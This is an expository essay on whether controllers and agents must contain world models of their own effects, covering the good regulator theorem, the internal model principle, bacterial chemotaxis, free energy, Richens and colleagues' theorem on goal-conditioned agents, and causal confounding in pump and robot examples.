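Suppose a delivery robot reads an unreliable battery gauge in the morning and learns its job in the afternoon. The gauge has four readings, which imply a 90%, 50%, 50% or 10% chance that the battery can last a long trip. If the only possible job is worth accepting when the chance is above 60%, the robot needs to store only a yes or a no. If there are also jobs worth accepting above 30% and above 70%, it has to distinguish 90%, 50% and 10%. It doesn't need to distinguish the two middle readings, because they imply the same chance. The robot then stores the probability, whatever labels it uses.

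The general proof has the same two halves. Observations that imply the same probabilities have the same best action in every task, so the smallest adequate memory stores them identically. If two observations imply different probabilities, and at least one possible task has a different best action under each, the memory must store them differently. So $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$.

This is an improvement because the conclusion is about something inside the regulator that affects what it does. But the conditions are demanding. The regulator has to act optimally, and memory has to be scarce enough that it stores no more than it needs. A robot with a large disk could instead save every gauge reading, but its memory would still have to contain enough to work out the probabilities, so the scarcity of memory matters less than the optimal choices and the variety of tasks. The robot's memory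 also provides only an estimate of the battery's present state, not a prediction of how driving will change it.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries a different repair, which does without probabilities for the system's states. He measures the complexity $K$ of a record, such as a room's temperature over a day, by the length of the shortest program that would print it. A regulator is good if the record is simpler with it than without it, and the difference is $\Delta$. Ruffini shows that any explanation of the record as the joint product of a world $W$ and a regulator $R$ has a probability of at most

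$$C \cdot 2^{M(W:R) - \Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $M(W:R)$ is the number of bits one saves in describing the world if one already has a description of the regulator. He concludes that a large $\Delta$ makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world. On this account even a simple on/off thermostat carries a compressed model of its house, since its settings reflect the fact that heating warms the room and the speed at which the room responds.

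A wedge under a door is a problem for this conclusion. On a gusty afternoon, a record of how far the door stands open might take 10,000 bits without the wedge and almost none with it. But the wedge can't share more information with the world than it takes to describe the wedge, which might be 100 bits. Ruffini's bound makes an explanation with so little shared information extremely improbable, yet wedges do hold doors. The bound gives this result because his starting assumption favours simple worlds so heavily that every explanation involving such complicated gusts is improbable, whatever regulator it includes. So the bound seems to reflect that assumption more than what regulators need.

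### Copying the disturbance

Conant and Ashby called regulators that respond only to errors primitive and inferior, because some error must always occur. When a cow's blood cools, for example, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. The cow can also respond to the cause of cooling. When an experimenter blows ice-cold air past it, its brain gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold air. Control engineers rely on error control constantly, and their own theorem about internal models is about controllers of this kind.

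Suppose a drone is meant to hover at a fixed height, and its controller adds one newton of thrust for every metre the drone is below that height. Someone hangs a package weighing two newtons from it. The drone sinks until it is two metres too low, where the controller adds the two newtons needed to support the package, and it stays there. If the controller added ten newtons per metre, the drone would settle only 20 centimetres too low, but it still wouldn't return to the target height.

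The usual cure is to add a running total of past errors:

$$u(t) = k_P\, e(t) + k_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $e$ is the error, $u$ is the extra thrust, and $k_P$ and $k_I$ are constants. While the drone is too low, the total keeps growing, and so does the thrust. The total can stop changing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies exactly the two newtons the package needs. Engineers call this integral control.

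The integrator's running total is a model in a very limited sense. When the error is zero, the total stays constant, as the package's weight does, so it copies how this disturbance behaves over time. An integrator can't fully cancel a wind that pushes the drone up and down every ten seconds. To do that, the controller needs a component that oscillates with the same period.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalised this in the 1970s as the internal model principle. Under this principle, a controller can bring the error to zero despite variations in the thing it controls only if it uses feedback and contains "a suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics of the outside signals (quoted in Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*). Those signals include disturbances and any moving target the controller has to follow.

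The principle is rigorous, but its scope is limited, partly because it applies only to controllers that eliminate the error completely. An on/off thermostat keeps a house comfortable without meeting that standard. As Ruffini points out, it has no integrator, and the temperature keeps swinging around the set point.

A more important limit is that the controller needs very little information about the thing it controls, which is where its own effects occur. As long as the loop is stable, the integrator will hold the drone at the right height even if nobody has measured the drone's mass or the efficiency of its rotors. Stability depends partly on correcting in the right direction. If someone connected the controller backwards, so that more throttle meant less thrust, every correction would make the error worse. So the controller may need little more information about its own effects than their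 direction, which can be set by the wiring.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind an abstract version of the principle, which doesn't require linear equations:

1. The environment that produces the disturbances receives no input from the controller or from the thing it controls.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays in them.
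3. While it is in a target state, the controller's state changes in a way that doesn't depend on its input.
4. Once everything has settled, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole.

If all four assumptions hold, the controller's settled behaviour is a simplified copy of the environment's. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth very hard to justify. The third also fails in many ordinary cases. For example, a drone that has to stay within half a metre of its target in gusty air must keep responding to its sensors even while it is within that distance.

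Without the fourth assumption, a theorem still holds, in which the controller models the whole settled system, including itself. This sounds much closer to a model of the controller's own effects, but like the forecast of the pump's usual day, it leaves out actions the controller doesn't normally take. The model is also a mapping that an outside observer draws between two systems. It can be trivial, because even a part of the controller that ran independently of everything else would satisfy the definition.

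A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an introduction to the abstract theorem, complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, adding that the interesting claim is that working controllers do satisfy the assumptions. That claim is empirical, and the theorem can't establish it.

### What a bacterium stores

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has something very like the drone's running total. It alternates between swimming straight and tumbling to face a random new direction. When the concentration of a nutrient rises, its receptors become less active and it tumbles less, so it tends to keep swimming toward higher concentrations. If the concentration then stays high, the receptors return to their original activity within minutes, so the bacterium can detect a further rise. Biologists call this return perfect adaptation.

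The adaptation depends on small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, model how one enzyme adds these tags and another removes them. In the simplest account, tags appear at a constant rate $r$, and disappear at a rate proportional to the receptors' activity $a$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = r - b\,a$$

Suppose $r$ is 1 per second and $b$ is 2 per second. The number of tags, $m$, is then steady when the activity is 0.5. If extra nutrient lowers the activity to 0.2, the receptors gain 0.6 tags per second. More tags make the receptors more active, and $m$ stops rising only when the activity is back at 0.5. The number of tags is therefore a running total of past errors. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes the cell as storing this integral as methyl groups.

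The arrangement doesn't depend on precise quantities. If a cell made twice as much of the enzyme that adds tags, the activity might settle at a different level, but it would still return to that level after each change in the nutrient. Experiments support this. Yi, Huang and colleagues report in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that adaptation stays precise despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved.

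So the bacterium has an internal model in the control engineer's sense, but only of an unchanging background. When the concentration keeps rising, the tags lag behind, the activity stays low and the bacterium keeps swimming. A cell that also adapted perfectly to steady rises would respond to swimming steadily toward food the same way it responds to no change in concentration.

The bacterium also causes much of the change it senses. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that each turn affects which concentrations the cell meets next, and that this can keep its sensors and motors away from their resting state. The tags don't distinguish a rise the cell caused by swimming from one that would have happened anyway. Chemotaxis works without that distinction because the cell has reason to keep going in either case.

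### Beliefs that an observer can assign

The internal model principle doesn't cover an on/off thermostat or a robot like Brooks's Herbert. To get a theorem that covers every regulator, Virgo and colleagues counted the beliefs an observer assigns to a regulator as its model.

They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that work in steps. At each step, the agent's state $x$ determines an action, $r(x)$. In response, the environment moves from state $y$ to $y'$ and produces a sensor reading $s$, so that $(y', s) = e(y, r(x))$. The agent then moves to a new state, $u(x, s)$.

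The observer decides what counts as success. The *good set*, $G$, contains all the combinations of an agent state and an environment state that the observer finds acceptable. For example, the observer might require a room to be warm, or the agent's own body to be warm. A *regulating set*, $R$, is a non-empty collection of combinations within $G$ that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

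For example, suppose a simplified timer pump has a battery that holds between 0 and 3 units of charge. The pump has no sensor. It alternates between running, which uses one unit, and resting, when the sun restores one unit unless the battery is full. It succeeds if the battery never reaches 0. This is guaranteed if the pump is about to run with 2 or 3 units, or about to rest with 1, 2 or 3, so those five combinations form a regulating set.

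The observer now assigns beliefs with a *belief map*:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}$$

The pump "believes" that the charge is 2 or 3 when it is about to run, and that it is 1, 2 or 3 when it is about to rest. These beliefs change sensibly. If the charge was 2 or 3 before the pump ran, it must be 1 or 2 afterwards. The pump's next belief, that the charge is 1, 2 or 3, is a little vaguer but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow this as harmless forgetting. If the charge was 1, 2 or 3 before a rest, it must be 2 or 3 afterwards, which is what the pump then "believes".

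In general, the beliefs are consistent if, for every state and every reading,

$$\{\,y' : (y', s) = e(y, r(x)) \text{ for some } y \in \psi(x)\,\} \subseteq \psi(u(x,s))$$

The left side contains the environment states that a careful reasoner would still consider possible after the action and the reading, and the right side contains those that the observer says the agent considers possible.

The proof that every good regulator passes this test starts from the definition of a regulating set, which is one that the machines never leave: if $(x, y)$ is in $R$, so is the next combination. Since $(x, y)$ is in $R$ exactly when $y$ is in $\psi(x)$, this means that if the true state of the environment is among the agent's assigned possibilities now, it will be among them at the next step, as consistent beliefs require. Because $R$ lies within $G$, every possibility that the agent "believes in" counts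 as success. The argument also works in reverse, so a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it as having consistent beliefs and always succeeding according to them.

The theorem holds so widely because its two halves are the same fact in different notation, which is also why it can't show how the pump works. The model the observer attributes to the pump includes the pump's effect on its own battery, since the observer's reasoning uses the fact that running uses up a unit of charge. But the pump itself has two states and no sensor, and nothing in it represents a unit of charge.

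The model assigned to the pump also depends on the observer's choices. If the pump starts a run with a full battery, only two combinations recur, and they form a smaller regulating set. An observer who uses that set would assign the same pump the belief that the charge is exactly 3 before running and exactly 2 before resting. If the pump would also work with a larger battery, an observer could equally well assign it a model of that battery.

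The belief attributed to the doorstop never changes because a doorstop has only one state. The belief is roughly that the world is in a state where the door stays open, so the attributed model is trivial. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective. Each clue changes the detective's state and narrows the list of suspects, perhaps from five to three to one, and different clues would have led to a different suspect. The beliefs attributed to the detective therefore probably reflect real knowledge.

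They say the detective is highly "intertwined" with the environment and the doorstop isn't, but they don't yet have a way to measure this. Most simple robots are somewhere in between. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that every designer of a regulator should start by building a model. They seem right to reject it, since the theorem applies equally to a regulator found by trial and error, such as a doorstop picked from a box of wedges.

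### Whatever persists

Virgo and colleagues' theorem grew partly out of an effort to clarify the claims of a more ambitious theory, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle starts from the fact that anything that persists spends most of its time in a limited range of states. If a person's temperature is normal 99% of the time, finding it normal has a *surprisal*, $-\log_2 p$, of about 0.01 bits, while finding it abnormal has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits. One can therefore redescribe staying alive as keeping surprisal low.

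A system can't easily calculate the surprisal of what it senses, because that depends on hidden causes. Free energy is a substitute that is never smaller than the surprisal:

$$F = -\log p(o) + D\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big)$$

Here $o$ is what the system senses, $s$ is the hidden cause of $o$, $q$ is the system's belief about $s$, and $D$ measures how far $q$ is from the correct belief. A system can lower $F$ by improving its beliefs, which reduces $D$, or by acting so that it senses something less surprising. On this view, anything that persists behaves as if it modelled its surroundings.

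Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, defend the free energy principle but distinguish two ways of using it. Two swinging pendulums that affect each other fit the mathematics, and each can be described as inferring the other's state. They call this "mere" active inference and accept that it is only a description. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects its actions by the free energy it expects to result from them. A system that really works that way uses a model, because it compares the predicted results of different actions.

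Their example of the adaptive kind is Tschantz and colleagues' simulated bacterium, which learned to swim toward food by minimising expected free energy. The simulation shows that prediction is one way to do chemotaxis, but the methyl-group account of real bacteria suggests that chemotaxis doesn't require it.

The main criticism of the principle is that it applies to too many things. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that pendulums and people share the kind of stability the principle describes, so it can't explain why only people have goals. Her main example is the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts, partly by using AI to forecast demand and weather. The centre gets its power from the same grid, so it depends in a weak sense on its own success. But if the power failed, the centre would work again once it came back, like a phone that has been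 recharged. Nave thinks only a system that has to keep rebuilding itself, as a cell does, can have its own existence as a goal.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that generality is an advantage in a modelling tool. That's fair, but a description that fits pendulums can't be evidence that successful action requires a model. Nave's example also shows that rebuilding oneself and choosing by forecast are separate properties. The control centre acts on its forecasts but doesn't rebuild itself. A bacterium does rebuild itself, and no one has shown that it forecasts. Premise 3 is about forecasting, so neither the free energy principle nor Nave's objection to it settles whether the premise is true.

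Kiverstein and colleagues also discuss more technical objections. Some critics say the mathematics applies only where a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, which would leave out the active role an agent is supposed to have. Others say it ignores history, because a system that returns to its steady state loses all trace of its earlier states. Kiverstein and colleagues think systems that never quite settle could avoid the second problem, but say nobody has yet built the formal models needed to show this.

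### Controllers that use up their own supply

Conant and Ashby's proof compares regulators while holding the probabilities of the system's states fixed. That is reasonable for weather, which doesn't depend on what a greenhouse does. But suppose the greenhouse's heater has enough oil for only ten cold days in a winter that has fifteen. The oil level is now part of the system's state, and how often it is low depends on the regulator. The rule that is best for each day taken separately leaves the greenhouse unheated for the last five cold days. The theorem doesn't apply to this case, because its proof doesn't allow for actions that change the next day's state.

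The internal model principle assumes that the controller doesn't affect its environment. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares the outside world to an orchestra, and the controller and the thing it controls to an attentive but passive audience. A battery that the controller drains therefore can't be part of the outside world. It has to be part of the thing under control, which the controller needs to know very little about.

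As the drone's battery runs down, the same throttle setting gives less thrust, and the drone starts to sink as if someone had added weight. The running total grows and opens the throttle further, which keeps the drone at the right height but draws more current from a nearly empty battery. Until the drone falls, the controller fully compensates for its own effect on the battery, with no information that it has such an effect. An engineer would add a voltage alarm that makes the drone land early, which is another fixed rule.

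Wentworth's theorem comes closest to requiring a model of one's own effects, because it doesn't specify what the unknown state is, so that state could be the system's effect on a resource it uses. Suppose the delivery robot has an ageing battery, and nobody knows how much charge it now uses per kilometre. It makes a short test drive and sees how far the gauge falls. Later it may be offered a trip of any length, and whether it should accept depends on how fast its driving drains the battery. To choose as well as possible for any trip, it has to keep enough information from the test drive to work out the probabilities of the different rates. It would then be storing an estimate of its own effect on its battery and using it to decide. If it only had to decide whether to accept one fixed route, it would be enough to store a yes or no.

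## Whether an agent with many goals must learn what its actions do

The delivery robot had to store an estimate of its own battery use only because someone might offer it a trip of any length. A theorem by Richens and colleagues, which recovers a model from an agent's choices between goals, takes this idea much further. An agent that does the same thing every day can satisfy the good regulator theorem, but it would fail most of the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

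### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about *goal-conditioned policies*, which take a goal as an input. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal can also include alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

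The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible agent. For every goal of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the best possible robot deals with the fault 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 deals with it at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or whether its preferences are consistent.

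They assume that the world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Take the pump whose battery, starting from half charge, ends up low after an hour of pumping with probability 0.7. Suppose an agent that can pursue many goals now controls the pump, and an experimenter wants to recover the 0.7 from its choices. The experimenter gives it a goal with two alternatives:

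- Press a green button, then pump for an hour from half charge on ten occasions, with the battery ending up low at most $k$ times.
- Press a red button, then do the same, with the battery ending up low more than $k$ times.

Between occasions the agent has to return the battery to half charge, however long that takes. It can't influence how many of the ten hours leave the battery low, so it should press the button for the likelier result. If $k$ is 6, the chance of at most six low results is about 35%, and it should press red. If $k$ is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, and it should press green. The agent therefore switches at 7, and the experimenter subtracts a half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 occasions, the switch would come at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The experimenter only has to see which button the agent presses first.

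An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. Each occasion uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so ten occasions make a goal of depth 21. For a flawless agent and a probability of 0.7, the bound is about 0.145 at that depth and about 0.0145 at depth 2,001.

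A failure rate of 0.9 makes the bound only about three times as large, even though such an agent may succeed just a tenth as often as the best possible one. The increase is small because, when a goal is long, a bad bet is far less likely to succeed than a good one. Over 1,000 occasions, for example, the chance of at most 600 low results is practically zero, so an agent that bet on it would do far worse than a failure rate of 0.9 allows.

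### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative at depth one, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for an agent whose goals all end with the next step. They consider a world in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, so an observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot rule out that the agent is in such a world, whatever the probabilities are.

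When actions have different effects, an agent with immediate goals still needs to know which action is better, but not by how much. To keep the battery from being low an hour from now, it has to idle instead of pumping. It would make the same choice if pumping left the battery low 11% of the time and idling 10%. Similarly, the drone's height controller needed to know little more than the direction of its own effect.

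The main theorem doesn't cover the thermostat or the vehicle at the lamp, both for this reason and because each has just one goal. The theorem is therefore compatible with the robots Brooks built, but it conflicts with his more general claim if that claim extends to agents that can take on long and varied tasks.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried their method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Agents acted at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model of the world from what they saw, and used it to plan. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. A separate program then gave the agents either-or questions and reconstructed the probabilities from their choices alone.

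For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with the shortest goals to 0.034 with goals five times as long, and then levelled off at about 0.031. For agents with 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155.

The levelling off probably reflects errors in the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent would have tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If each combination has five equally likely outcomes, the frequencies it sees in 100 tries will be wrong by about 0.03 on average. So the program seems to have recovered the agents' models almost perfectly, including their errors.

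Every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still extracted models from their choices, which is good evidence that this can be done. But these agents had explicit models by design, so the experiment provides no evidence that an agent trained without a model will acquire one.

### Randomised agents, hidden states and fewer goals

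Real agents often choose at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For randomised agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, because the chances of the two results add up to one. It can therefore achieve a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the battery. Below that rate, the error still shrinks as goals get longer, but the guarantee is weaker. For a probability of 0.7 and 1,000 occasions, the error is at most 0.019 for a flawless agent and 0.030 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

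The extension to hidden states applies even to an agent that gets the same reading whatever happens. Suppose the pump has no voltmeter, but the experimenter still judges it by the battery's actual charge. Since the agent has no deadline, it can press a button and then act at random until the ten occasions have happened. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and the agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

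This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state. If the goals were about readings that never changed, every way of acting would do equally well and the agent wouldn't need to know anything. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents were penalised for taking a long time. An agent that can't see the charge can't learn about it from its own experience, so someone would have to supply the information. The theorem shows what an agent needs to be competent, but it doesn't show that an agent in this position could become competent.

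Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal makes the agent choose between trying for several low-battery results in a row and trying to avoid a low result once. If the battery ends up low with probability 0.7, a flawless agent will choose three low results in a row (probability 0.343) over avoiding one once (0.3), but it will choose avoiding one once over four in a row (0.240). An experimenter who sees these two choices can conclude that the probability is between 0.682 and 0.725. The experiment with 20 states used goals of this kind, and Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

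### Agents that are good at some things

No real agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions from the present state alone, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal long enough that the agent will fail at it more often than that. Small disadvantages compound over many steps, so an agent that is 95% as likely as the best one to complete a single step is less than half as likely to complete 14 such steps in a row.

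Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent on one transition at a time, and recover probabilities only where it does well. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops when looking for the pen and paper. A drawback is that the tester already needs a good estimate of a probability to decide whether the agent passes.

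Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only a low average failure rate across the test goals and reaches a weaker conclusion. The original theorem guarantees an accurate model at any failure rate below one if the goals are long enough, whereas Nayebi's upper bound on the model's average error never falls below the average failure rate, however long the goals are.

Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) has a similar restriction. It proves that an agent able to carry out a range of instructions must have a partial model of the world, which covers actions in the situations where they do what the agent intends. For example, a grasping movement can pick up a block when the robot hand is next to it,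 but not from across the room.

This matters for resources because many goals aren't about them. If people always charge a robot overnight and never send it far, it must know the streets to meet its goals, but it doesn't need to know what driving does to its battery.

### When the stock is part of the state

None of these theorems is specifically about resources, but their assumptions can apply to a battery. If the battery's charge is part of the state, the transition probabilities include how each action changes it. Anyone who recovers these probabilities for the pump can work out how it affects its own battery by comparing pumping with idling. So for an agent that meets the theorems' conditions, premise 4 needs no separate argument.

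Leaving the charge out of the state would not avoid this. If the state of a delivery robot's world includes only the robot's location, the chance that it reaches the next street also depends on how far it has already driven. That breaks the assumption that the present state and the action fix the probabilities of what happens next. A resource can be left out of the state only if it makes no noticeable difference to what happens, like the mains electricity that runs a thermostat. Premise 4 seemed to require the same condition.

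Time is an exception because the goals in the theorem have no deadlines. A robot could wait a year for its battery to recharge and still count as fully successful.

### Losses too rare to matter to the bound

Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of crashing on each drive, and that after a crash someone repairs it and it carries on. For a flawless agent and goals of depth 101, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{100}} \approx 0.014$$

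The permitted error is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero is allowed. Goals of this depth involve 50 drives. The chance of no crashes in 50 drives is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, so the robot should bet on no crashes. A robot with no information that crashes were possible would make the same bet, even though the chance of at least one crash is about 39%. The two robots would first bet differently at 69 drives.

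Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with imperfect performance or limited goal depth may not have to learn about unlikely transitions. A flawless agent needs goals of depth 200 for the error bound to fall below the probability of a 1% event, and goals of depth about 2,000 for a 0.1% event.

An agent that was flawless at every possible goal of depth 101 would have to know about crashes, because one of those goals is to crash. Given that goal, a robot that treated crashes as impossible would have no reason to drive rather than stay parked. But few owners would train or test a delivery robot on that goal.

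The bound doesn't include the size of the loss. An agent can overlook a million-dollar crash as easily as an equally rare one-dollar crash, unless its goals depend on the difference.

### Losses that are permanent

Suppose each drive has a probability $q$ of permanently destroying the robot. The proof requires the robot to return to its starting state after every drive, which a destroyed robot can't do. If the goal requires 50 drives, the robot can complete them only if it survives the first 49. The chance that it survives all 50 is $(1-q)^{50}$, and the chance that it is destroyed on the last one is $(1-q)^{49}q$. A flawless agent chooses the first alternative whenever $q$ is below one half, however many drives the goal includes. So its choices on these goals would be the same whether a drive destroyed the robot 40% of the time or one time in a thousand.

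Permanent loss is much more common than destruction. Once the coding agent has spent $10 of its $20, it can't get back to having $20 unless someone gives it more money. Recharging a battery doesn't reverse its wear. If the state includes a clock because a deadline matters, no state ever recurs. As stated, the theorem covers resources that renew themselves or that the agent can replenish, but not those it can only use up.

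Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could require an animal to learn a world model, because the animal would have to succeed without repeated attempts. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish it for a world in which death is one of the states, because an animal can't return from death.

The failure of the proof also doesn't show that an agent can do without a model of permanent losses, because other choices could reveal what it knows. For instance, the robot might hand a parcel to a courier instead of driving. If the robot has a 95% chance of surviving the drive and delivering the parcel, it should drive when the courier's reliability is below 95% and use the courier when that reliability is higher. An experimenter can vary the courier's reliability to find where the robot switches. This takes one drive at most, so it doesn't matter whether the robot could come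 back for another.

Nayebi proves a theorem about choices of this kind. An agent compares the chance of some future observation with a lottery whose odds it knows, at $K$ evenly spaced odds. The average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most

$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average failure rate. With 50 different odds and a flawless agent, the typical error is at most 0.01. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed worlds assumes that every state is reachable from every other, but this one, for partly observed worlds, states no such assumption. It therefore seems to cover permanent losses. Nayebi also shows that a single even bet isn't enough, using a small world that ends up in one of two states and stays there forever. An even bet reveals only which is likelier, much like the robot's choice over 50 drives.

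The conclusion is less surprising than the original one, though, because the theorem assumes competence at something very close to forecasting. In Nayebi's set-up, the agent only places the bet, and the environment then carries out a fixed series of actions. The theorem also doesn't explain how a robot could learn the odds of its own destruction, which would have to come from other robots' accidents, a simulation or its designers.

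*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) offers another result that doesn't assume the agent can undo its losses. It concerns what an agent must remember if nobody tells it which of several worlds it is in. Suppose some delivery robots have new batteries and others have worn ones, and the gauge reads half on both. A robot with a new battery should make the long trip now, while one with a worn battery should recharge first, because running flat would ruin the battery. If one policy does nearly as well as possible with both batteries, its memory when it chooses between the trip and recharging must differ between the two cases.

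How much the robot's memory must differ between the two batteries depends on how much a wrong choice loses. Suppose that every robot reaches this point soon, that the wrong choice loses the equivalent of ten deliveries, and that the policy falls short of the best possible result by at most one delivery with either battery. Yamin and colleagues' bound then implies that someone who read the robot's memory could tell which battery the robot had at least 90% of the time.

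But the memory might hold only a flag that means "recharge early", not a forecast. To recover what each action does, Yamin and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the memory is enough to work out every action's value for a set of goals that test the next step.

### Information that an agent may not use

Richens and colleagues show that a model can be recovered from an agent's policy, but they don't claim that the agent uses that model. Their proof treats the policy as a rule that gives an action for each history and goal, so it would also apply to a printed table of answers. A table that lists which button to press for each value of $k$ contains the information that pumping leaves the battery low 70% of the time, but nothing in the table predicts what pumping will do.

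The best reply is that no machine could store a table with an answer for every goal. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, Cifuentes's formula implies roughly $2^{600}$ goals with just two alternatives and a depth of three. An agent that handles all of them must therefore work out the answers somehow, and predicting the results of its actions is an obvious way to do that.

This is a good argument about agents that are that general, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof uses only a small set of goals, which a table could easily cover. Prediction is also not the only way to compress the answers. An engineer could run a planner on a large computer, train a small network to imitate its choices, and install only the network in the robot. The planner uses a model, but the network might learn shortcuts that give the same answers without one.

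Zhu explains that training a language model to predict text can teach it both which action people take in a situation and what happens after an action, because the text contains both. A language-model agent might therefore accurately answer a question about how much of its budget a search will use, but still choose its next search without estimating how much that search will use.

Poor performance is also hard to interpret. A robot that keeps accepting long trips and running out of charge might have a wrong estimate of its battery use, or it might have a good estimate and plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For this robot, the false model could include a battery twice as large. An observer can attribute that model to the robot, but the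 robot needn't contain it.

A researcher has to look inside an agent to find a model that it uses. They could search the delivery robot's network for a quantity that tracks how much charge it uses per kilometre, double that quantity, and see whether the robot starts turning down long trips. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning if the researcher assumes the robot will respond sensibly to the change. If the robot's choices don't change, it isn't using that quantity to decide, though the information may be elsewhere in the network.

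## Telling one's own effects from other changes

A delivery robot that makes the same trip every Tuesday could learn that its battery will be at 40% on Tuesday evening. That forecast might be accurate, but it wouldn't help the robot decide whether to make the trip, because it doesn't cover the charge the robot would have if it stayed at the depot. To choose, the robot needs a separate forecast for each action it could take, and the difference between those forecasts is its own effect on its battery.

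Statisticians write $P(o \mid a)$ for the chance of result $o$ on occasions when action $a$ happens, and $P(o \mid do(a))$ for the chance of $o$ if someone makes $a$ happen whatever the circumstances. The two can differ enough to lead to opposite decisions.

### Heavy use in times of plenty

Suppose a farmer runs a pump from a solar battery and checks the weather forecast every morning. The sun adds 10 units of charge on a sunny day and 4 on a cloudy one. Heavy pumping uses 5 units and light pumping uses 2. Over 200 days, half of them sunny, the farmer pumps heavily on 90 of the sunny days and 10 of the cloudy ones. The table gives the battery's net gain per day.

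| | Sunny day | Cloudy day | Average on the days the farmer chose it | Average if done every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pumping | +5 | −1 | +4.4 | +2 |
| Light pumping | +8 | +2 | +2.6 | +5 |

In the farmer's records, the battery gains 1.8 units more on days of heavy pumping. But heavy pumping lowers the gain by 3 units in any weather. The records are misleading because the farmer pumped heavily when it was sunny. To correct for this, one averages over the weather as it usually is, not as it was on the days the farmer chose each action:

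$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weather. The uncorrected averages are right for guessing the evening's charge from how much the farmer pumped. But a controller that took over from the farmer and used these averages to keep the battery full would pump heavily every day, and the battery would gain 2 units a day instead of 5.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a similar medical case. A model predicted that pneumonia was less risky for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors already treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have endangered them.

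A system can also make this mistake about an action it has just taken. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box is which always opens the one with the prize. A network learns from records of the expert's choices that leave out what the expert knew. It learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the network has to choose, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it will predict a prize with probability 1, but the correct probability is one half.

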